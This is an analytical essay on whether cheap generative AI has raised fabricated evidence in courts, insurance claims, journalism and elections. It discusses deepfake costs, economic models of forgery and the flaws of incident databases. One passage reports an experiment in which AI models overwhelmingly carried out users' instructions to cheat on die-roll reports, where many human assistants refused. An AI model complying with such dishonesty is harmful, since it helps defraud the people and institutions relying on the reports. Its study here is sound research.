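# Has Cheap Generative AI Increased Fabricated Evidence? The Record in Courts, Insurance, Journalism and Elections

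## What counts as fabricated evidence, and what became cheaper

Fabricated evidence is an item presented as a true record but made or altered to deceive whoever must decide on it, such as a judge, insurance adjuster, newspaper editor or voter. People forged deeds, letters and photographs long before computers. Since about 2022, when ChatGPT reached a mass public, forgers have also had generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It made many kinds of fakes almost free to produce, and a lot of people expected a large increase in them.

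It is hard to tell whether fabricated evidence has increased, partly because the people who count fakes count different things. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video of a person or event, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. Many deepfakes are jokes, so calling something a deepfake does not mean that anyone tried to deceive. A conventional fake is one made without generative AI, such as an edited photo, a forged invoice or a real picture with a false date. Anyone who leaves conventional fakes out of a count cannot tell whether forgery grew or forgers just changed tools.

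An item counts as fabricated evidence if someone offers it as a true record and someone means to deceive. Much of the AI material included in tallies of fabricated evidence does not meet both conditions.

*'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) describes a database of political deepfakes that researchers at Purdue University built. Most of the entries were satire, followed by deepfakes that aimed to harm someone's reputation, and then entertainment. Satire is not fabricated evidence, because nobody offers it as proof of anything. But the same clip becomes fabricated evidence if someone removes the satirical context and posts it as leaked footage.

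Honest mistakes are different, because people do offer them as true. An invented citation is a court decision, quotation or source that an AI model made up and a person then filed, often without knowing it was made up. According to Arizona Mirror's *Arizona Court of Appeals*, judges there warned that they may sanction anyone who files one, even if the person did not mean to mislead. That rule makes sense for punishing carelessness but not for counting fabrications, since a lawyer who trusted a chatbot did not intend to deceive anyone.

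Then there is AI material whose makers openly declare it. One Arizona case tests that boundary about as hard as a case could.

### The Pelkey video

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother said that he believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two men probably could have been friends. Wales wrote the words. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that she meant to sway the judge.

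She disclosed that the video was made with AI. According to the appeal opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the figure introduced itself as a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and imposed a sentence of 10.5 years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

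On September 30, 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The defence had not objected at the hearing, so the three judges could step in only for a fundamental error, which they found. They compared the video with photographs from an earlier murder case of a dead police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs were close to the limit of what was allowed, but they recorded a real moment. The video, the judges wrote, "does not reflect actual events". They thought it merged what the family believed Pelkey would have said with Pelkey's own voice. They pointed to the figure's claim to be "a true representation" of him and wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

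Disclosure was the contested point on appeal. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family argued that the video clearly credited the sister and was no different from any other video at such a hearing. Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, answered that it did not disclose who wrote the words. She also objected, according to an Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News, that a relative reading the same lines aloud would not have conveyed the same authenticity. The two sides may partly have been addressing different questions, since a viewer can know that software made the face without knowing who wrote its words.

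By the definition above, the Pelkey video is not fabricated evidence. Nobody told Lang that the footage was real, and trying to move a judge is different from trying to deceive one. Wales says the video "was not offered as evidence". The same video would have been fabricated evidence if she had presented it as a message her brother recorded before he died. The case belongs in a history of AI in the courts because it did real damage to a sentencing, but it should not be included in a count of fakes.

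In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, by contrast, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a deepfake video of a witness to a California court as authentic testimony. *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, a February 2026 paper by CivAI and the National Center for State Courts, describes how the judge noticed a nearly motionless face and strange cuts. The exhibit failed at authentication, where a court decides whether an exhibit is what the party offering it says it is. The Pelkey video would arguably have passed, since it was an AI video of Wales's brother and she presented it as one. The National Center for State Courts' guidance cards for judges similarly treat acknowledged and unacknowledged AI material separately.

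The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. It stems from the same technology, because people who know that evidence can be faked may doubt real evidence. But the evidence in these cases is real, so counting the liar's dividend as fabrication would confuse two different problems.

### What a fake costs

The fall in cost is real, though uneven, and some of the famous numbers deserve a second look.

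The cost of fabrication has fallen most steeply for voices. Making even a poor voice clone used to take eight hours of recordings, according to NPR Illinois (2024). FlowingData's *Making a convincing deepfake* (2020) describes how two artists made a fake Richard Nixon speech about a moon disaster, for which a voice actor spent days in a studio re-recording hundreds of snippets of Nixon, each a few seconds long. By 2023, the business professor Ethan Mollick could clone his own voice within seconds by paying $5 and uploading two minutes of himself talking, as he describes in One Useful Thing's *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself*.

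The best-known price comes from January 2024, when a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice went out to New Hampshire voters. Paul Carpenter, the street magician who made the audio, told NBC News that the work took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, though both figures rest on his word. The $150 he received for the job is better supported but less often quoted. Carpenter showed the payments, and the political consultant who hired him confirmed the sum to the Associated Press (Ramer 2024). The $1 was the price of the software, and the consultant presumably paid more because he did not want to learn to make the audio himself.

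Fake video of a real person became cheaper a few years later. In *I created my own deepfake*, Lee (2019) describes spending two weeks and $552 to put one face over another in a video. In 2023 Mollick made a talking video of himself from a photo and a minute of speech, which took eight minutes and cost $11, according to WGCU News (2023). By then HeyGen was selling video doubles to anyone who sent in a two-minute clip, with no specialised skill needed, according to Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023). In *You can now create deepfake videos*, Arzheimer describes making one on a free trial with about ten minutes of work after the filming, though the voice sounded slightly robotic. The comparison is loose because Lee swapped a face, while the later videos are talking heads. All three later experimenters also copied themselves, so they had the subject's full cooperation.

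The 2026 prices are list prices for short clips. Atlas Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing* gives Google's rate as $0.10 per second at 720p, or $0.50 for five seconds. eesel AI's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* gives the same rate, with sound included and no free tier. Google's earlier Veo 2 model cost $0.35 per second on an older Google price list. invideo's *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* lists a short clip from Grok Video 1.5 at $0.80 and eight seconds from Google's Veo 3.1 at $3.20. The highest per-second rate it lists is roughly 17 times the lowest. Paying these prices does not guarantee a video of a particular person. For example, the editing app CapCut blocks input images that contain real faces when customers use the Seedance 2.0 video model, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

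Many routine decisions rest on still images. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) notes that banks process cheques from pictures, employers reimburse staff who photograph a receipt, and insurers pay for damage they have only seen in a photo. The law firm made its own examples, including a photo of minor car damage that AI made look worse and a fabricated lunch receipt. It doesn't say what they cost to make, but each is a single image. The older Google list charged $0.03 per image. For OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the vendor WaveSpeed estimates $0.006, $0.053 or $0.211 per image, depending on quality, and warns that a team expecting to pay about five cents often ends up paying eleven. The price of an image was already trivial and has not clearly fallen since the older list, but image quality has improved.

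| Item | Before 2022 | Around 2024 | 2026, or latest dated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | Eight hours of recordings for a poor copy, per NPR Illinois; days of studio work for the Nixon speech, per FlowingData | $1 and under 20 minutes in January 2024, per NBC News | From $30 on criminal markets in September 2025, per Kaspersky (2025); ordinary synthetic speech about $0.04 a minute, per Google |
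| Damaged-car photo | No dated figure | $0.03 an image, per Google | $0.006 to $0.21 an image, per WaveSpeed |
| Forged receipt | No dated figure | $0.03, as one image | $0.006 to $0.21, as one image |
| Short video of a real person | $552 and two weeks in 2019, per Lee | $11 and eight minutes in 2023, per WGCU News | $0.50 for five seconds, per Atlas Cloud, if the service accepts the face |

The first column has gaps because nobody seems to have recorded, for example, what it cost to retouch a photo of a car bumper in 2019. Forging a receipt can never have cost much, since a word processor was enough, so AI may have saved receipt forgers very little money.

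In the last column, Google's voice price is for a generic voice, not a copy of a particular person's. The security company Kaspersky's prices come from advertisements on darknet markets, where sellers offered fake voice messages from $30 and fake video from $50. Kaspersky's headline was that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper, which is the result of dividing the top of the old price range, $20,000 a minute, by the bottom of the new one. The lowest price fell sixfold, from $300 to $50.

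The skill needed is harder to measure, and the best evidence on it is already dated. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023) asked people with advanced computer skills to make a deepfake of a person saying a set sentence, using limited media files. Of 39 participants who had a fixed time and could use any tool, 23.1% produced a complete fake with audio and video. Of 29 others who used tools the researchers had chosen, 58.6% succeeded. Much of the difficulty was apparently knowing which software to use, and consumer services have since removed most of that difficulty. CivAI remade the *Mendones* fakes with a popular consumer model and says anyone with a cheap monthly subscription can now make better ones in moments.

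### Three questions about the flood

Asking whether cheap AI increased fabricated evidence combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the total number of fakes rose, whether AI replaced older methods, and whether fakes succeeded more often, meaning that the decision-maker accepted them. The second question is about substitution, where someone uses AI to make a fake they would otherwise have made by conventional means, so the total does not rise.

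Answering any of these questions requires incidents, meaning documented cases in which somebody used a fake, rather than warnings or demonstrations. The *Mendones* video is an incident, while Debevoise's car photo and CivAI's remakes are demonstrations, which show only what is possible.

A hypothetical example shows why counting incidents alone is still not enough. In 2023, an insurer receives 10,000 claims with photos. Of these, 100 include a fake photo, all made with ordinary photo editing, and the adjusters catch 20. In 2026, it receives 20,000 such claims. Now 200 include a fake, 150 of them AI-made, and the adjusters catch 60 with better software.

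The detected count, the number of fakes somebody caught and recorded, has tripled from 20 to 60, and newspapers would report that number. The denominator, the total number of items among which someone counted the fakes, has doubled from 10,000 to 20,000. Prevalence, the share of all items that are fake, whether caught or not, is 1% in both years. Dividing the detected count by the denominator is also misleading, because it gives 0.2% and then 0.3%, an apparent 50% rise that comes entirely from the better software.

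In this example, the number of fakes doubled from 100 to 200 only because the number of claims doubled. AI replaced photo editing but didn't raise the rate of forgery, which stayed at 1% of claims. The share of fakes that got through fell from 80% to 70%, although the number the insurer paid rose from 80 to 140. A real insurer would know only how many claims it received and how many fakes it caught, 20 and then 60, and would have to guess the rest.

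Real denominators can also be narrower than they look. Tuquero quotes Meta's figure that AI content made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on its platforms for the 2024 elections. That denominator includes only material that fact-checkers had picked out and rated, not everything people posted. The figure is therefore some evidence of which methods deceivers used, but almost none of whether deception increased.

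## What theory predicts when a fake costs less to make

Cheaper tools change the behaviour only of people whom the old price was holding back. To see who they are, it helps to write down the choice facing one would-be cheat. On average, a fake pays if

p·G − (1 − p)·S − c > 0

where p is the chance that the fake passes, G is the gain if it does, S is the penalty if somebody catches it, and c is the cost of making it, including the forger's time.

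The reasoning comes from the economics of crime, particularly an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that criminals have much the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. People offend when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Becker's p is the chance of conviction, the reverse of p here. His model also subtracts the punishment from the proceeds, which the offender keeps after a conviction, whereas a fake that someone catches usually earns nothing. A forger who is caught therefore usually loses the gain and also faces the penalty. A 50% increase in the chance of getting caught should deter forgers more than a 50% increase in the penalty, even if they have no particular taste for risk.

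### Two illustrative cases

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a fake photo in a small insurance claim has a 60% chance of fooling the insurer. The claimant gains £400 if it does and loses £200 if it doesn't. Before the cost of making the fake, the expected gain is 0.6 × £400 − 0.4 × £200 = £160. The claimant can therefore expect to lose £40 if a photo retoucher charges £200 for the fake, but to gain £159 if an AI tool makes it for £1.

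Suppose a forged document in a lawsuit has a 50% chance of passing, would win £50,000 if it passed and would cost the forger £100,000 if the court detected it. The forger would lose £25,000 on average even if the document were free to make. Forgery would be profitable only if the chance of passing were above two in three, and free software does not raise that chance just by lowering the cost of production.

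Cutting the cost of a fake from £200 to £1 gives a new reason to forge only to people whose fake is worth between £1 and £200 to them, before the cost of making it. People whose fakes were worth more than £200 already had a reason to forge, and for them AI replaces another method. The model therefore predicts the most new forgery where there are many small gains and light penalties, such as in expense claims, and much less in high-stakes litigation.

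The penalty in a small claim can be far more than £200, though. Debevoise notes that many property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact. If someone with a real £1,000 loss uses a fake photo to add £400 to the claim, and the insurer enforces the clause, S is at least £1,000. The customer then loses £161 on average by using the fake, even if it costs only £1 to make. If the insurer instead pays the honest part of the claim, S is close to zero. The deterrent therefore depends on what insurers do and whether customers know about it.

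### If AI also makes fakes more convincing

So far only c has moved. If AI raises p as well, the lawsuit looks quite different.

| Average gain or loss from the fake | Small claim | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| It costs £200 to make | −£40 | −£25,200 |
| It costs £1 | £159 | −£25,001 |
| It costs £1 and p is 0.2 higher | £279 | £4,999 |
| It costs £1 and p is 0.2 lower | £39 | −£55,001 |

Each 0.1 added to p raises the cheat's expected gain by a tenth of G + S, which is £60 in the small claim and £15,000 in the lawsuit. The higher the stakes, the more a fake's quality matters relative to its price. Better checking lowers p, and in these examples it could cancel most of what the cheat gained from the cheaper tool.

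Whether p has risen depends on who examines the fake. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) cites controlled studies in which photorealistic still images defeated trained observers. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) finds through manual forensic analysis that people with very little technical skill can now imitate the general appearance of an identity document, but that the models do not reproduce the material and texture a forensic examiner inspects. A fake passport might therefore get past a website that checks only the layout but fail when someone inspects the material. Someone defending a £50,000 lawsuit also has good reason to hire an expert, while an adjuster with a £400 claim does not. I would therefore guess that p rises more for small claims, where the cost of making a fake already matters.

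Low cost can also raise p indirectly. According to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), attackers can now keep generating versions until one looks right for its audience. If failure carries no penalty, they can also send out every version. A fake with a 10% chance of fooling people has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. Anonymous social media posts might work this way, but insurance claims do not, because the first failure may end the attempt.

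### How the people deciding might respond

The formula treats G and p as fixed, but judges, insurers and employers can change both once they know that faking is easy.

Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, model an arbiter who must set a sum of money, such as damages, after hearing from a party who knows the true figure and can exaggerate it. In the general version of their cost function, exaggerating by d costs κd², where κ (kappa) measures how hard falsification is. The party exaggerates until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at d = 1/(2κ). The arbiter can also calculate this amount, and subtracts it to reach the true figure.

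When κ is ½, the party exaggerates by 1 and spends ½ to do so. If falsification becomes half as hard, so that κ is ¼, the party exaggerates by 2 and spends 1. When falsification is cheaper, the party therefore falsifies more and wastes more money on it, but the decision stays correct. When κ is 0, the exaggeration has no limit and the party's evidence is useless to the arbiter.

That result is reassuring only if the arbiter knows κ, as Emons and Fluet assume. An arbiter who still subtracts 1 after the party has started adding 2 will award too much. That mistake is plausible when the cost falls suddenly, so the model is compatible with a burst of successful fakes that fades as decision-makers adjust.

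Insurers made this kind of adjustment long before generative AI. *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud*, from the University of Michigan Business School, describes Keith Crocker and Sharon Tennyson's analysis of nearly 13,000 car-accident injury claims. For each extra dollar of financial loss, insurers paid about 71 cents on sprains, which are hard to verify, and 78 cents on injuries such as fractures. Underpaying lowers G for cheats, but people with real sprains also receive less.

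Job applications offer a more recent comparison. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared workers on a large freelancing site who were given an AI tool for writing cover letters with workers who were not. After the tool arrived, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. The letters were not fakes, but they had been useful evidence because they took effort to write, and with the tool they no longer did. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. The equivalent for insurers would be to stop trusting photos, which would limit fraud but make claims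 harder for honest customers.

### The argument that demand sets the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, give a different reason to expect little change, arguing that how much misinformation people consume depends mostly on demand, not supply. They think extra supply would spread further only if misinformation had been scarce or people had wanted more than they could find, and that neither was the case. Misinformation was already cheap to make, and much of it went unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little of it, while a small group of very active users with strong partisan views or low trust in institutions consumes most of it. Because attention is limited, new false posts mostly compete with old ones.

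They reason similarly about quality. Photoshop could already make false images look real, and many people who spread falsehoods never bothered to use it. Misleading content is also so much rarer than reliable content that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance.

*Don't Panic Yet*, which updates the case after the 2024 elections, adds evidence that persuasion is hard. In one experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. The price of making material was clearly not what limited the advertisers' influence.

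The data on visual misinformation fit this view fairly well. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) classified about 150,000 posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Real media in a misleading context made up 60% of the image posts and 76% of the video posts. Reposting an old picture with a false date costs nothing, so AI-generated images can't be cheaper.

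I think the argument is strong for posts that compete for a mass audience and weak for most of the other evidence at issue here. An insurer has to decide on every claim it receives, and a judge has to rule on a contested exhibit whether or not anyone wanted to see it, so a forger in those settings needs only one reader. The number of fakes there is limited by the number of claims and disputes, together with the costs and risks in the formula. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

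### Volume, targeting, speed and newcomers

The best evidence on whether generative AI increases the volume of material made for mass audiences comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. The site copied articles from other sites almost word for word until September 20, 2023, when it began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that its daily output rose 2.4 times. They compared the new output with a busy earlier period because the site had slowed down just before the switch. They can't rule out that something else changed inside the operation. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the old ones.

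More articles do not mean more readers, so this doesn't directly refute the demand argument. But Wack and colleagues think most of the articles were there to make the site look like a genuine newspaper, so that readers would believe a few invented stories. One of those stories, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought yachts, reached tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress. If Wack and colleagues are right, the large number of cheap articles raised p for a few fakes.

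Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) argue in *Slopaganda* that older propaganda gave everyone the same message, while generative AI can fit the message to each person's location, habits and personality. Simon and colleagues reply that targeted political ads have small effects and that AI does not make it cheaper to reach people, a point Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also make in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute). The sceptics seem to me more convincing about elections. But targeting was never the main obstacle to faking evidence for an insurance claim or a lawsuit, because the forger already knows who will look at the fake and what they want to see.

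Fieldwork helps check how much people want to deceive. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) found that Indian creators of AI political content often made its origin obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risk, which is roughly what the formula predicts when S is large. They gained more from AI by working across languages and formats, and by evading detection, than from deception.

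A better reply is that AI fakes can be made quickly, which matters when demand exceeds supply for a few hours. On January 3, 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. AI-made pictures of him under guard went viral when no official image of him in custody existed, according to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026). Euronews (2026) found that the official account of the Portuguese party Chega had shared one and that several online news outlets had presented it as real. This meets the condition that Simon and colleagues set, since people wanted a picture and none was available. Outdated photos and videos also circulated after the raid, according to The Standard's *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture* (2026).

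The last reply concerns people who have never faked anything before. The formula leaves out their discomfort at being dishonest. If someone would pay £300 to avoid that discomfort, the small claim above isn't worth faking at either price. If AI reduces that amount to £100, the claim becomes worth faking.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how delegating a task to a machine affects honesty. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules, and about 15% when they could set the machine's goal on a dial between accuracy and profit. People apparently cheat more when they can have a machine do it without giving it explicit instructions to cheat.

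A forger usually has to say what the fake should show, since a receipt needs a restaurant and an amount. The closest experimental condition had participants write instructions in plain language. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of those instructions asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that people requested more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. The larger difference was in obedience. About half of the human assistants refused to cheat fully when told to, while the AI models, which date from 2024 or earlier, overwhelmingly complied. So AI may draw in new forgers less by easing their conscience than by replacing human retouchers who would have refused.

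Survey evidence suggests there are many potential newcomers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 36% of 1,000 US consumers said they would consider digitally altering a claim photo or document, including 55% of Generation Z and 12% of baby boomers. The question was hypothetical, and the survey came from Verisk, which sells anti-fraud services to insurers. Some respondents may also have had mild edits in mind. In Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud*, 52% called it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see.

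### Four signs of a causal effect

The theory allows for a large rise in fabricated evidence, a small one, or a burst that fades, so only data can show which has happened. Four signs would suggest that cheap AI caused a rise.

Theory predicts that the total number of fakes should rise, not only the share made with AI. In the Community Notes data, notes about AI-made images and videos climbed steadily while notes about edited ones stayed fairly stable. If AI had only replaced Photoshop, notes about edited ones should have fallen. This is some evidence that AI added to the fakes on X, but Community Notes also expanded around the world over its lifetime, and more note-writers would find more fakes of every kind.

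If generative tools increase fabrication, the rise should follow their release. Chrysidis and colleagues found jumps in notes after new image and video generators came out, but timing alone is weak evidence. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) reports that malicious internet addresses in a public database jumped by 1.12 million immediately after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Criminals are unlikely to have put a new chatbot to use that quickly, and without a comparison group, the jump could be due to something else that happened around then.

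A staggered release makes a much better test. The petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses Australia as the comparison and shows that the countries had followed similar trends before the release. An insurer could do the same with claim photos if an image tool reached one of its markets later than the others.

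The rise should also be largest where the cost fell most. Cost fell most for cloned voices, so fake recordings should have increased a lot. Forged receipts and old photos with false dates cost almost nothing to make before AI, so AI should have barely increased their number. If every kind of fake grew at the same rate, a general increase in dishonesty or in checking would explain the growth better than lower costs would. The pattern would be less clear if AI also raised p, because fakes could then increase even where cost had never been the obstacle.

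Finally, detection effort should have stayed constant, or the analyst should correct for the fakes that people missed. Otherwise better software can raise the number of fakes caught even if forgery hasn't increased, as in the earlier example of the insurer. Better generators can have the opposite effect. Chrysidis and colleagues found that both specialised detectors and general AI models got steadily worse at telling real images from AI-made ones as the generators improved. An insurer that kept the same software would then catch a shrinking share of the fakes, and its count could stay flat while forgery rose.

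## Incident databases and the fakes they miss

Claims that AI fakes are surging usually rest on incident databases, which collect news stories about AI causing harm. Most of these databases include a fake only if a journalist hears about it and decides to cover it. They can therefore show that a kind of fake exists, but are much less useful for judging whether it has become more common. They are least complete for fakes that end up in insurers' claims files or court exhibits.

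### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is the oldest of the well-known collections. Its home page describes its subject as harms or near harms from AI systems in the real world, and compares it to the databases that aviation and computer security use to learn from failures. Anyone can send in a report, and the site's guidance is to submit when in doubt. There is no settled definition of AI, so the database doesn't use a fixed one, and its editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. In mid-November 2026 the newest entries included a fake video of a Slovenian surgeon selling a parasite remedy and a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan.

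Yearly incident totals have risen steeply. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. TechRound (2026) gives 346 for 2025, of which the news site Cybernews classed 179 as deepfakes. The two 2025 totals probably differ because editors keep adding incidents to a year's total after the year has ended. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

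The editors number each incident, so the numbering shows how quickly they add them. They added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 108 in the next three months (Atherton, 2026). They added 148 from May to July 2026 and another 210 in the next three and a half months, which brought the numbering to 1828 by mid-November. The monthly pace therefore rose by more than three quarters in about a year.

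But the pace depends on what the editors choose to look for. Around the start of 2026, they added an entry on a deepfake from a 2020 Indian election. After seeing reports of AI-made media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press for cases that foreign outlets had ignored. Of the 25 political incidents in the batch for May to July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The AI Incident Database's roundup for the previous three months describes similar searches of Balkan news.

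Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 sorts all 148 incidents by theme, with 27 under scams and impersonation, 12 under sexual images, and 19 under legal, policy, journalism and formal-record failures. Forged exhibits would seem to belong in the last group, but none of its titles describes one. Eleven of the 19 concern court or tribunal papers with invented citations and similar errors, which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin tracks far more completely in a specialist database. The others include a book with misattributed quotations and a State Department map that mislabelled African countries. None of the 148 titles mentions an insurance claim.

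The political group has more, with about 18 of its 25 titles describing fake footage, pictures or endorsements, such as a satellite image altered to suggest that an Iranian strike had destroyed an American radar in Qatar. Some of the others may have been mockery, which is impossible to tell from a title, although the editors generally leave out political satire. Only four of the 18 come from outside Kosovo.

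That leaves a handful of cases in which a picture misled someone making an official decision. In St. Petersburg, Florida, someone used a ChatGPT image of a nonexistent homeless man in false reports of burglary and sexual battery. In Daejeon, South Korea, a fake picture of an escaped wolf misled the authorities searching for the animal. An image of a fire that never happened set off an emergency investigation at a South African school. An apparently AI-generated picture won a photography competition in Inner Mongolia before the organisers took the prize back. The earlier batch includes a similar allegation, that officials in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh submitted AI images to win a national water award.

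General fabricated evidence does appear in the database, but only in very small numbers. A single incident can also cover many fakes. For example, one covers dozens of police call-outs in the Netherlands, all prompted by fake videos of home intruders.

### Counting with language models

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger collection that is almost entirely automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models from OpenAI then classify each AI-related event as an incident, meaning that AI led to actual harm, or a hazard, meaning that it plausibly could. The harms include injury, disruption of infrastructure, breaches of rights and damage to property. Neither definition requires deception, so the totals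 include car crashes and lawsuits over layoffs as well as forged videos.

The monitor's software can class odd things as incidents. In December 2025 an automated system landed a plane in Colorado after an emergency in flight. The software classed this as an incident because the system "directly led to harm avoidance", according to the OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025). Another incident entry, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), comes from a general article saying that the volume of deepfakes had grown by nearly 900%.

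The software also attaches new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events, so a case that returns to the news with an arrest, a trial and a sentence could be counted several times. The OECD doesn't verify the entries, and in November 2024 it replaced its classification method. Its staff are reclassifying older events to match, but until they finish, differences between events before and after that date may partly reflect the change in method.

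The OECD listed about 16,379 incidents and hazards in mid-July 2026 and about 18,100 by early October. That rise of some 1,700 in under three months is more than all the incidents the AI Incident Database had numbered by the end of July, though some of it may come from older events. The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests that the press now writes more about AI of every kind. That share is the closest thing to a denominator in any of these collections, but it doesn't measure prevalence, because it compares harm stories with other stories. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, similarly tracks how the proportion of coverage shifts among 14 themes.

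The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes about 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database and has a language model relabel them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so it is not a third independent count. The researchers have spot-checked the labels but have not yet validated them systematically. The labels still help show what the database contains. Systems for making video, voices or images account for about half of recent incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, and most of those the tracker attributes to malicious actors are frauds, scams or targeted attacks.

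The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository is a separate public collection. Longterm Wiki's *AIAAIC Repository* describes it as independent and as covering controversies as well as incidents. A dispute over an AI product could therefore qualify even if no one made a fake, so the repository's total is a poor measure of forgery.

### The vendors' counts

Companies that sell deepfake detection also publish incident counts, which journalists often quote. Resemble AI, which sells both an AI voice generator and a detector, compiles its counts from public reports. Its figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile.

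Resemble AI's *Q1 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* counted 163 incidents, a number that eSecurity Planet's *AI Deepfake Scams Surge* repeated. Three months later, Resemble AI's *Q2 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (2025) put the first quarter at 345 and reported a 41% rise to 487. Measured from the original 163, the rise would have been almost 200%. Its *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) then gave 2,031 "unique" incidents for July to September, but its *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) gives only 1,567 unique incidents for the whole year, drawn from 3,253 reports.

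The most likely explanation is that the quarterly figures counted some incidents more than once. With the revised first quarter, the three figures add up to 2,863, which is less than the 3,253 reports but more than the 1,567 incidents. The quarterly figures were probably closer to counts of news stories. They rose fourfold from the second quarter to the third, but much of that increase may have been repeated reports of the same incidents.

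The company's definition was also loose. Its first-quarter timeline of "major deepfake incidents" includes a flight attendant's discrimination suit against Delta Airlines, with no mention of AI. The second-quarter timeline includes Disney and Universal's copyright suit against the image generator Midjourney, as well as two sets of invented citations. The third-quarter timeline includes a picture of a flooded television studio that someone made as a demonstration, to warn viewers about fake storm damage. It also includes a photo of seized drugs from the police in Westbrook. The department used ChatGPT to add its logo, and the software changed the lettering and colours of the evidence, inadvertently by the company's own account.

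Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* listed about 2,400 incidents in September 2026. Of these, 773 involved damage to brands and reputations, 517 sexual images of adults or children, 461 political disinformation, 424 consumer fraud and 193 corporate fraud. The database has no category for court exhibits or insurance claims.

In November 2026 the privacy software company Surfshark merged incidents from Resemble AI, the OECD and the AI Incident Database into one series. Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) counts 2,430 incidents since 2020 that involved fake video, images or audio and had press coverage. Of these, 768 were fraud.

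| Year | AI Incident Database, all AI harms | Surfshark, deepfakes | Resemble AI, deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Fewer than 100 | 22 | No figure |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | 19 | No figure |
| 2022 | No exact figure | 41 | No figure |
| 2023 | No exact figure | 170 | No figure |
| 2024 | No exact figure | 399 | No figure |
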